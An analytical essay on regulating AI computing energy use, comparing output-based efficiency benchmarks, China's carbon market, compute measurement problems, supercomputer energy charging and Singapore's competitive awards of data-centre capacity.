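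A correction factor turns the rule into a cap by scaling every firm's allocation so that the total fits. If the cap is 20.1 and the formula would produce 40.2, each firm gets half its usual allowances. Elm and Oak are then both short of allowances, and as they cut their computing, the factor rises again. The market settles with the factor just below 1. At that point Elm does 11.3 units of computing and Oak does 8.9, and energy use is 20.1 despite the growth in demand.

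The subsidy remains because a firm that computes more still gets a bigger share of the fixed total. The allowance price is 0.059, but it would be 0.030 under fixed allocations with the same energy total. Fischer reaches the same general conclusion for emission permits, finding that sharing a fixed total by output keeps emissions at the cap but makes permits more expensive.

These figures assume that Elm and Oak know how their own computing affects the correction factor. Each has about half the market, so an extra unit of computation earns it only about half the subsidy the formula suggests. A firm with a tenth of the market would get 90% of it. If many small firms ignored their effect on the factor, no price would balance the market while their hardware stayed the same, because together they would still want to do at least 40 units of computation. The regulator would have to rely on penalties,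 or allocate only some of the allowances by output and auction the rest.

| Basis for free allowances | Is total energy fixed? | Does more computing earn more allowances? |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a past year that never changes | Yes | No |
| Current output, fixed benchmark | No | Yes |
| Current output, with correction factor | Yes | Yes, at other firms' expense |

Golombek and colleagues stress that when a regulator combines several kinds of allocation and increases the allowances per unit of output, it also has to reduce its other free allocations or sell fewer allowances to keep the total number of allowances the same.

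### Evidence from China's carbon market

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, is the world's largest and works as a tradable performance standard. It began with power stations and expanded in late 2024 to cement, aluminium and steel. A power station first receives allowances based on its past output, and at the end of the period the regulator adjusts them to match its actual output. The regulator therefore does not know how many allowances it will issue until the period ends.

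In *China's unconventional nationwide CO2 emissions trading system*, Goulder, Long and colleagues (2022) simulated 2,392 generating units under these rules and compared the results with those of a fixed cap that cut emissions by the same 4.3%.

| | Benchmarks | Fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 3.6 billion yuan | 2.7 billion yuan |
| Allowance price per tonne | 117 yuan | 68 yuan |
| Change in electricity output | −0.1% | −2.3% |
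| Part of the emissions cut due to lower output | 6% | 57% |
| Effect on consumers | −1.3 billion yuan | −48.2 billion yuan |
| Effect on producers | −2.3 billion yuan | +45.5 billion yuan |

The benchmarks cost 34% more for the same reduction in emissions. As in the example of Elm and Oak, generators with emissions below their benchmark produced more electricity, while others produced less or closed. China used several benchmarks. A single benchmark for all fossil-fuel generators would have cut the cost of each tonne of reduction by about 14%, but the dirtiest generators would have lost more money.

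Goulder, Long and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in *China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System*, using a newer model that includes the rest of the economy and runs to 2035. In their model, benchmarks and a cap cost almost the same in the first few years, but benchmarks cost about 6% more over the whole period. The early costs are close mainly because China already taxed the covered industries more heavily than others. Those industries were therefore producing too little, and the output subsidy created by benchmarks partly corrected this. The gap grows later because stricter limits raise the allowance price, which increases the subsidy.

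Golombek and colleagues estimated a larger effect when they simulated Western Europe's electricity market with total emissions held fixed. Allocating permits by output, rather than by past emissions, almost doubled the permit price and raised the cost to society by up to 70%. Gas-fired power generation expanded, displacing some coal but also some renewable energy.

All three studies are simulations, so they show what profit-maximising firms would do, not what firms did. Their results for electricity might also understate the cost for AI. The 2022 study of China assumed that a 10% rise in the price of electricity reduces demand by only about 2%, so even a cap does not reduce output much. In Bornstein and Bedi's model with k = 1, a 10% rise in the cost of computation reduces the amount used by about 5%. If demand for AI is that responsive, a subsidy for computing would change behaviour more.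 It would also do more harm in an industry that pays less tax than others, because there would be no shortfall in output to correct.

China has so far kept its approach. According to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026), a new five-year plan aims to cut carbon emissions per unit of product in the market by around 3%, and the government will extend the market to petrochemicals and chemicals. But Goulder and colleagues wrote in 2025 that policymakers were seriously considering a switch to a fixed cap. They also found that auctioning a growing share of the allowances is a possible compromise, which in their model would lower costs by 29 to 43%, depending on how the government used the money.

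### What the rule does well

A firm still keeps the full value of any energy it saves, so the subsidy for computing does not weaken the reward for better hardware, and the higher allowance price increases it. If Oak cut its energy intensity by 0.1, it would save about 0.9 allowances under the benchmark of 1 and about 1.0 under the fixed allocations, but the saving would be worth about 26 times as much under the benchmark.

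Replacing hardware could also save far more energy than moving work between firms. If Oak bought chips as good as Elm's, the two firms would use 16 units of energy, 22% less than with no scheme. Both would then have spare allowances and no buyers, so the allowance price would fall to zero. To keep rewarding better hardware, the regulator would have to lower the benchmark below 0.8. A firm also needs the allowance price to stay high long enough to pay for the new chips, and it could not count on that if it expected its rivals to upgrade too.

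Efficiency benchmarks also raise prices less than a fixed cap does, which is better for customers and gives them less reason to turn to foreign suppliers. In the 2022 simulation, a fixed cap with free allowances made electricity scarcer and more expensive, so consumers lost 48 billion yuan and producers gained almost as much. A strict cap on inference could likewise make AI services more expensive and AI companies more profitable.

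Goulder and colleagues point out that a performance standard also adapts to economic conditions. In a boom, firms produce more and receive more allowances, whereas under a cap the number of allowances stays the same and their price rises. A government that does not want to hold back a growing industry may prefer a performance standard. In climate negotiations, the Chinese government has emphasised its need for economic growth, and a target for emissions per unit of output does not commit it to a particular level of total emissions.

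However, protecting output is a drawback if the regulator wants to slow the development of powerful AI, because the rule gives the firms with the best hardware an incentive to do more of that development.

### Rebound

Better hardware can lead firms to compute more even without a subsidy, because each operation becomes cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox if use grows so much that total energy consumption rises. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as it learned to use coal more efficiently.

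Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that AI is showing rebound effects, in which efficiency gains lead to greater total use. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the chips had become more efficient. Data centres have reduced the energy they use for cooling and other overheads, but their total energy use has risen. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of Google, whose total emissions kept rising even though it cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Google also abandoned its long-standing policy of carbon neutrality.

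These examples show that efficiency has not been enough to reduce energy use, but they don't show how much of the growth in energy use it caused. AI systems also became more useful over the same period, and people would have used them more even if the hardware had not improved. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge a contrary case, in which forecasters during the dot-com boom wrongly predicted runaway energy use by computers, partly because they had not allowed for large improvements in data centres.

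Bornstein and Bedi's model includes some rebound, but its assumptions rule out Jevons' paradox, the outcome that most worries Luccioni and her co-authors. In the earlier example, a firm computed 41% more when better hardware halved its costs. If its chips were twice as efficient, it would use 29% less energy, compared with 50% less if its computing had stayed the same. For energy use to rise, computing would have to more than double when its cost halved, which is impossible in the model for any positive k.

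A performance standard adds to the rebound effect because, when a firm improves its hardware, each unit of computation uses less electricity and also leaves the firm with more allowances to sell. A fixed cap on energy prevents total energy use from rising.

This difference matters because AI is growing. If total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown, average energy use per FLOP would have to fall by 60% a year to keep total energy use level. Chips that become 30% more efficient each year reduce energy use per FLOP by only 23%. If the benchmark tightened only at that rate, total energy use could nearly double every year even if every firm met the benchmark.

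## Measuring computation and efficiency

Whether a firm meets a benchmark depends on how the regulator measures its hardware. To apply Bornstein and Bedi's rule, a regulator has to know how much energy a firm used and how many operations it performed. Utilities already meter a data centre's electricity, but nobody has a comparable meter for operations. The regulator would have to estimate them, and published ratings for the same chip differ by a factor of ten or more. Firms L and M in the earlier example differed in efficiency by a factor of only 1.56.

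### Counting operations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per weight, according to a rule of thumb in *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026). A model with 500 billion weights would therefore perform 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations on a query of 750 tokens, close to Bornstein and Bedi's average. But many models activate only some of their weights for each token. If this one activated 50 billion, the query would take a tenth as many operations. Companies often keep the number of active weights secret, so the regulator would need the power to make them disclose it.

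The regulator could instead estimate computation by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their rated speed and by the fraction of that speed they achieved. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips, and considers cloud companies' billing records usable now. The records already include chip type, hours used and power drawn, but they omit chips that a company runs on its own premises. The fraction of rated speed is harder to determine. If 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s run all year, they perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their rated speed and 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 60%.

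Counting operations on the chip itself would be better. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that chips with these meters would take another four years to become widespread. A scheme that began before the early 2030s would have to operate without secure meters.

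Regulators also have no agreed list of what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one public set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, which would presumably include failed experiments. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold for training compute relies on figures that developers report themselves, as the revoked American threshold did.

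### Which rating to use

A chip's rated efficiency is its maximum speed divided by its maximum power, using figures the manufacturer publishes. Each chip has many maximum speeds, depending on how it is used. An H100 has ordinary cores and tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication, most of the work in AI. Both types of core are faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Tensor cores can also skip multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, which doubles their rated speed if developers have set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern.

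Bornstein and Bedi give the H100's maximum as 133.8 teraFLOP/s (1.338 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) "for 16-bit precision". Nvidia's product page gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores. That figure assumes sparsity, and the figure without it is half as large; Nvidia's 2022 description of the chip's design lists both. The same description lists a preliminary 120 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit work on the ordinary cores. Bornstein and Bedi's figure is evidently the final version of that rating.

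| H100 rating | TeraFLOP/s | FLOP per joule at 700 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | 34 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16-bit, ordinary cores | 133.8 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 16-bit, tensor cores, with sparsity | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit, tensor cores, with sparsity | 3,958 | 5.7 × 10¹² |

For most AI work today, the relevant 16-bit rating for an H100 is its tensor-core figure of 989 teraflops, more than seven times the rating Bornstein and Bedi use. They assume that a chip reaches half its rating and conclude that an average query takes one H100 about three seconds. Under that assumption, the query would take 12 seconds at their rating and 1.6 seconds at the tensor-core rating. They estimate that OpenAI would need 120,000 chips to handle 40,000 queries a second, but it would need about 480,000 at their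 rating or 65,000 at the tensor-core rating.

Their energy figures also suggest that the lower rating is wrong. They estimate that a query uses at most 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules, which implies about 6.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. An H100 limited to 133.8 teraFLOP/s would achieve less than a third of that at full power. The comparison is rough, because the energy figure and the number of operations may not describe the same model.

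Mistakes in the other direction are just as easy to make. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s as the H100's 16-bit peak without mentioning sparsity. A regulator that based its benchmark on Bornstein and Bedi's figure would allow 5.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. A firm running H100s at full power and half the tensor-core rating uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. It would receive 3.7 times the allowances it needed, and the scheme would not restrict any firm.

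Number formats will keep changing, too. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that exports of Nvidia's H200 to China would shrink America's advantage in AI computing to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a 4-bit format.

### Utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that it achieves. This is usually well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they draw power while they wait. Suppose a chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1,000 watts performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draws 800 watts. Its measured efficiency is 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, half its rated efficiency of 10¹².

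In inference, utilisation depends heavily on the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip handles at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it can use a single read for every request in the batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that raising the batch size from 1 to 64 on a single H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. The number of operations per token hardly changes with batch size, so the same chip performed over 40 times as many operations per joule.

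This disadvantages the small companies that Bornstein and Bedi want to help. A start-up with few customers often cannot fill a batch, so it uses more energy per operation than a large rival does with the same chips. It could make customers wait until enough requests arrived, but then they might prefer the rival. It could also buy inference from a large company that combines many customers' requests, in which case the large company would have the efficient chips and spare allowances.

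A regulator could spare small companies this disadvantage by estimating output from chip-hours and rated speed. But then it would give out allowances for operations the chips never performed, and a firm could earn them by leaving its chips idle.

### From the chip to the building

*TokenPowerBench* (2025) describes three levels at which to measure the energy of inference. The easiest is the chip, which has its own sensors. Measuring a whole server adds its processors, memory and fans, and a meter on the rack covers several servers. The building also uses electricity for cooling and converting power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 uses 0.2 joules on overheads for every joule that reaches the equipment.

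A firm in a building with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5 uses 36% more energy per operation than a firm with the same chips in a building with a PUE of 1.1. If the regulator measured energy at the chip, improving the cooling would not raise either firm's measured efficiency. If it measured energy at the building, a firm renting part of a data centre would be rated partly on its landlord's cooling, and the regulator would have to divide the overhead among tenants.

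PUE is useful for that conversion but misleading as a target. Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatts for computing and 3 for overheads, giving a PUE of 1.3. If the owner cuts the power used for computing by 2 megawatts and the overheads stay the same, the total falls from 13 megawatts to 11, but the PUE worsens to 1.375.

Companies that report their compute in gigawatts don't always say whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI says these figures most likely refer to the peak power of the computing equipment, but it isn't certain. If they referred to whole buildings with a PUE of 1.2, the equipment would account for only about 1.6 of the 1.9 gigawatts. The difference of 0.3 gigawatts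 is more than OpenAI's total at the end of 2023. Epoch AI is also unsure whether the figures include the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models.

### Useful work per joule

Even accurately measured FLOP per joule differs from useful work per joule, because some of the energy goes to moving data rather than to arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates the energy of inference on H100-class chips by adding up the energy used for computing, reading the weights, and writing and reading the model's record of the conversation so far. It treats reading a prompt separately from writing an answer. In a long conversation, the model reads a longer record for each new token, so two answers of the same length can use different amounts of energy on the same chip.

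Differences in chip design complicate the comparison further. Most AI chips fetch data from separate memory, but some, such as those made by Groq and Cerebras, have memory built in. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that comparing FLOP/s across designs is "comparing different units of work".

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduces an Epoch AI measure of inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing could therefore do almost 80% more agent work. A benchmark based on rated efficiency would miss this improvement, but one based on measured operations would capture some of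 it, since the chips would spend less time waiting.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures efficiency without counting operations. It replays the work of real coding agents on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power. A regulator could rate hardware this way, and a firm could not improve its score by performing needless operations. But the score applies only to coding agents, and companies would soon tune their systems to the test.

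### Charging scientists for energy

Supercomputer centres already ration computing on a small scale, as a compute regulator would for an industry. Many give each researcher a number of node-hours, where a node is one server. Some charge more per hour for machines with a higher peak speed. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied what would happen if centres charged for energy use instead.

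An initial survey of supercomputer users received 316 responses, although only 192 people answered at least 90% of the questions. Of those who answered the relevant question, 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used, but only 27% knew how much energy. About 30% had tried to reduce their energy use, and 39% of that group did not know how much energy they used. When choosing a machine, 46% considered performance very important, while 12% considered energy efficiency very important. More than 70% had at least four machines to choose from. Researchers probably pay attention to node-hours because they can run out of them.

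#### The charge

Charging only for energy would create a new problem. A researcher who reserved a server and barely used it would pay little, though nobody else could use it in the meantime. Kamatar and colleagues therefore charge the average of the energy a job uses and the energy it would have used at full power:

charge = (energy used + time × maximum power) ÷ 2

If a job runs for an hour on a 1,000-watt machine and uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, the charge is 0.8, the average of the energy used and the 1 kilowatt-hour the machine would use at full power. Saving 0.1 kilowatt-hours reduces the charge by only 0.05, so the formula halves the reward for saving energy in order to discourage people from occupying machines they do not need. An AI regulator could use the same formula to combine an energy cap with a cap on power capacity.

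#### Old chips against new ones

The researchers compared charging methods by running one job, a standard step in solving large sets of equations, on three generations of Nvidia chips. The table shows the results for two of the oldest chips and two of the newest. Rated efficiency and average power are calculated from the study's figures.

| | Two P100s | Two A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed per chip | 6.7 teraFLOP/s | 18 teraFLOP/s |
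| Maximum power per chip | 250 W | 400 W |
| Rated efficiency | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J |
| Time taken | 1,396 s | 926 s |
| Energy used | 635 kJ | 1,427 kJ |
| Average power | 455 W | 1,541 W |

The A100 is rated 1.7 times as efficient as the P100, but on this job the A100s used 2.2 times as much energy as the P100s. The ratings therefore overstated the A100's relative efficiency by a factor of almost four. A price based on time and peak speed was lowest for a single P100, even though it used 40% more energy than two P100s and took 66% longer. The new charge was lowest for two P100s and 46% higher for two A100s.

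The last row of the table complicates the result, because two A100s averaged 1,541 watts when their combined maximum is 800. The average was also between 1,500 and 1,600 watts when the researchers used one, four or eight A100s, so the measurement seems to cover a whole eight-chip server, including idle chips. The test is therefore better evidence about running a small job on a large server than about the A100 itself. The result also would not apply to most AI work, because the P100 has no tensor cores. But a regulator that relied on ratings would miss the waste from running small jobs on large servers.

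#### The simulation

Kamatar and colleagues then simulated 142,380 jobs, based on records from two computing clusters, on four machines of different ages. The whole workload used 328 megawatt-hours when simulated users always picked the machine with the lowest energy-based charge, and 486 when they always picked the one that would finish soonest. With a fixed allocation, users who chose the lowest charge could do 28% more work than those who chose the earliest finish. When users picked the lowest charge unless another machine would finish in half the time, the workload used 407 megawatt-hours, and the first 100,000 jobs finished as quickly as when users always chose the earliest finish.

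A second charge was based on carbon emissions instead of energy. It included a share of the emissions from making each machine, most of it charged in the machine's early years to encourage people to keep using old machines. Users who followed this charge used 491 megawatt-hours, 50% more than under the energy charge. Emissions from electricity nearly doubled, but total emissions, including the share from manufacturing, fell by 29%. A regulator that wants to save electricity and also keep old chips in use would face the same conflict.

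#### The game

The simulated users followed fixed rules, so the researchers also built an online game for real people. Players had to finish as many jobs as they could on four machines before their time or their allocation ran out. For one group, jobs used up the allocation according to running time. A second group had the same rule but could also see how much energy each job would use. A third group had the energy-based charge. After leaving out everyone's first attempt, the researchers had 207 plays by 90 people. They then discarded 15 plays that took less than a minute.

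| | Paid for time | Paid for time, saw energy use | Paid for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 3,262 kWh | 3,142 kWh | 1,928 kWh |
| Jobs finished | 14.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 |
| Energy per job | 225 kWh | 211 kWh | 199 kWh |

Showing players their energy use without charging for it made no significant difference. Charging for it cut energy use by 41%, the study's headline result, but the charged players also finished a third fewer jobs. Their energy use per job fell by only 12%. They finished an average of 9.7 jobs, which would have used 2,182 kilowatt-hours at the uncharged rate of 225 per job, so about four-fifths of the saving came from finishing fewer jobs.

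The researchers tried to give every group an equivalent allocation, but they had no exact way to convert hours into energy, and the third group seems to have received less. They found good evidence that the charge also changed which machines people chose. Among players who finished the same number of jobs, those who were charged for energy used significantly less of it. For 16 of the 20 jobs in the game, average energy use was lowest in that group. High energy use did not make players more likely to skip a job.

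The study supports charging for energy, but the effect is closer to 12% than 40% if the amount of work stays the same. The study also used a game with nothing at stake. AI companies already pay for their electricity, and their managers presumably know how much they use. The finding may apply better to their engineers, who choose chips for experiments without seeing the bill. An allowance scheme would affect those choices only if the company passed the cost on to each team.

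Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has tried something close to a benchmark, giving extra node-hours to jobs that draw less than a standard amount of power, according to Kamatar and colleagues. This can still reward higher energy use, because a job that draws 20% less power but takes 30% longer uses 4% more energy.

### Better figures without better hardware

Under an efficiency benchmark, a firm gains from any change that raises its reported output or lowers its reported energy use, including changes that save no energy.

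The crudest way to game the scheme is to perform needless operations. This padding earns the firm allowances and also makes its chips look more efficient, since a waiting chip draws most of its power anyway. For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draws 800 watts uses 2 picojoules (2 × 10⁻¹² joules) per FLOP. If its owner fills the waiting time with useless arithmetic, doubling the operations and raising the power to 950 watts, that figure falls to about 1.2 picojoules, which is below the regulator's allowance of 1.5 picojoules per FLOP.

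| | Before | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Energy per operation | 2 pJ | 1.2 pJ |
| Allowances earned per second | 600 J | 1,200 J |
| Energy used per second | 800 J | 950 J |
| Balance | 200 J short | 250 J spare |

The firm goes from buying allowances to selling them by wasting 19% more electricity. An inspector might recognise useless arithmetic, but other waste looks more legitimate. A firm could recalculate results instead of storing them, or keep using a model that activates all of its weights when one that activates fewer would give equally good answers.

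A firm could inflate its measured output even more cheaply by changing the chip rating it reports. If the regulator estimates output from chip-hours, a firm that runs 16-bit work on its H100s could report them at the 8-bit rating with sparsity, which is four times as high. A firm exactly at the benchmark would then receive four times the allowances it needed. The regulator could prevent this by requiring firms to use the rating for the format they run.

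Lower precision can also be a real improvement. If a company moves a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and the answers are just as good, it saves energy. A regulator could count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one so that nobody could inflate output by switching formats. But the company's allocation would then halve along with its energy use, as it would after an improvement in its algorithms.

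Firms could also reclassify work, since Bornstein and Bedi's scheme exempts research. At the benchmark of 0.913 in the earlier example, M is 0.34 allowances short for each unit of computation. If it relabelled 10 units of customer inference as research, it would save $3.4 million at $1 million per allowance. L earns a surplus on every unit, so it would relabel research as customer inference. Under Larsen and Dean's cap on research, every company would want as little of its work as possible to count as research.

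### Verified compute disclosures

Lifland proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customer inference, and that outside auditors check the reports. He calls these audited reports "verified compute allocation disclosures" and considers them necessary for almost any policy that slows AI down, other than switching off the chips. Even a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model requires someone to check what the company's chips are running.

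Under the disclosures Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log the chip-hours each job used, the type of chip, who ran the job and when. For inference, it would also log the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It would keep transcripts except where it has promised customers not to retain their data. It would then convert the hours into H100-equivalents and have both AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they improve AI's capabilities. It would also estimate idle compute, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

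The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the exempt category, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the supposedly exempt compute were really capabilities research, at least one such project would appear in the sample about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 45% in a single report, but about 97% over 12 weeks of reports. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

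The auditor has to establish that the company uses its visible compute as it reports and that it has no other compute. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to deceive its auditor, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap would allow. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%.

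Larsen and Dean also want false reports to have consequences. At first, companies could include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires them to publish. Later, the disclosures could become part of companies' financial reports or a separate legal duty. Larsen and Dean expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures internally, for fear of signing something untrue.

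These disclosures would mainly help a regulator detect reclassified work. Larsen and Dean designed them for a cap on research, so the logs record chip-hours but not energy. A regulator applying an efficiency benchmark would also need metered energy and the number of active weights in each model. It could then check a firm's claims against each other. In 1,000 hours of chip time, H100s can perform at most 3.6 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations without sparsity, so a firm that claimed 5 × 10²¹ would have made a mistake or used the wrong rating. The check would not catch a firm that padded its total with needless operations, because the chips would have performed them.

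## Awarding data-centre capacity by competition: Singapore

Singapore rations the power capacity of new data centres, so it never has to count operations. Companies submit proposals, and officials award the capacity without a formula, choosing the proposals they think will do most for the country.

### From a pause to a competition

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centres with 768 megawatts (MW) of capacity on state-owned industrial land, up from 12 centres with 307 MW in the previous five years. These figures come from a parliamentary answer by the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI), *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The growth worried the government because data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and in 2019 it told the industry that it was pausing the growth. It stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted their development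 on existing state land. Companies could still build centres that the government had already authorised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

The pause ended in 2022 with a pilot "Call for Application", run by the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (Caillavet, 2025), analysts had expected at most three winners and 60 MW. In July 2023 the agencies awarded about 80 MW to four applicants.

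The second call opened on 1 December 2025 and offered at least 200 MW. EDB's official fact sheet, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), reports more than 20 proposals and four winners, each with a provisional 50 MW. w.media's *Singapore's DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026) mistakenly gives the 200 MW total as the amount for each winner. All four will build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data-centre park.

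| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Winners announced | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
| Power usage effectiveness at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
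| Minimum green energy | None | 50% |

The 200 MW is about a seventh of Singapore's existing capacity of over 1.4 gigawatts (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). The government awarded 280 MW through the two calls in the seven years after the pause began, just over a third of what it had approved in the five years to early 2021.

### What applicants had to offer

EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the terms of the second call. A winning centre must earn a Platinum certificate under Green Mark, Singapore's rating scheme for green buildings. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) must be 1.25 or better at full load, which saves about 4% of the building's energy compared with the pilot's 1.3. Its IT equipment must meet a new national standard, SS 715:2025, which is meant to cut the equipment's energy use by at least 30%, according to the law firm Withers'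 guide, *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026).

The green-energy condition is the biggest change. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) asked applicants only for their best proposals on renewable energy. Applicants to the second call had to get at least half their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, fuel cells with carbon capture, or solar panels built into walls. The four winners promised more than half.

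Applicants also had to explain how they would strengthen Singapore as an AI hub, improve its international connections and make its digital infrastructure more resilient. They had to state how much they would invest and spend, and to propose other economic benefits, such as research, training or help for local companies.

Efficiency was therefore first an entry requirement and then one of several selection criteria. Any serious applicant could promise a PUE of 1.25, so the choice among those who did must have depended largely on the other criteria. In effect, applicants bid with promises of research partnerships and greener power instead of the cash an auction would have raised. That makes it much harder to tell whether the public is getting fair value for the capacity.

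### Compared with a formula

Under Bornstein and Bedi's rule, a company and its competitors can all work out the company's allowances from its output and the regulator's benchmark. An applicant in Singapore could not do this, because the agencies said only that they would assess proposals "holistically" against published criteria, and their fact sheets give no weights or scores. An applicant could not tell whether another $50 million of research spending would make up for using less green energy. Laforga (2022) reported in *Singapore Sets Efficiency Targets as Data Centre Reopening Kicks Off* that the agencies first shared the pilot's criteria with the industry in a closed meeting.

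The agencies also kept discretion over how much capacity to award. The second call offered "at least" 200 MW, and possibly more for new forms of green energy. A separate programme, the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, invites proposals from companies that can offer the country something exceptional.

Discretion lets officials consider benefits that no formula measures well and reject a proposal that meets every target on paper but looks unlikely to work. A fixed award also avoids the subsidy for computing that output-based allowances create. An operator gets 50 MW however much computing its customers do, so it can't gain more capacity by running useless operations.

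#### Who gets the computing

The four 2026 winners are colocation operators, not AI developers. They rent out space and power to customers who typically install their own machines, and DC Byte's market research report *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) lists all four among the region's main operators. The pilot's winners included two companies that develop AI, Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In the second call, however, the agencies chose which operators could expand and largely left them to choose their customers.

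This also means that Singapore does not control how much computing the new capacity will support. A 50 MW award used entirely for chips could run the equivalent of about 59,000 Nvidia H100s at the efficiency of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, or about 39,000 at that of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Scarce power already gives tenants a reason to bring efficient chips. The operator also has to involve them in meeting its commitments, because the call includes a request for measures "with users" to make better use of equipment.

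Small operators probably do worse in a competition than under a formula, which gives something to every firm it covers. In 2026, more than 16 applicants got nothing. A small firm would struggle to match a large one's investment and research commitments. During the pilot, the agencies were also expected to favour experience of running data centres in Singapore, according to Newswav's *Singapore Resumes Data Centre Development, Aims to Build Sustainable Data Centres*. Koh (2026) reports in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* that all four winners in 2026 already ran several centres there. The agencies have not named the losing applicants, so outsiders cannot tell how many were small or new. However, one pilot winner, the Chinese operator GDS, was a relative newcomer that had begun expanding into Southeast Asia only about two years earlier.

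Unlike small operators, small AI developers could rent space from a winning operator, but scarcity lets the winner charge more, much as free allowances enrich the firms that receive them. Existing data centres also benefit. They keep their capacity without competing for it, which is a form of grandfathering, and the limits on new centres make that capacity more valuable.

#### Selling an award

Neither of EDB's fact sheets on the second call provides for operators to trade capacity. Each award goes to a specific proposal with its own commitments. In Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*, the lawyer Nicholas Hanna advises investors and buyers to account for these commitments in any deal. An operator might be able to sell a whole data centre with its obligations, but it would be unwise to assume it could sell 10 of its 50 MW to a rival.

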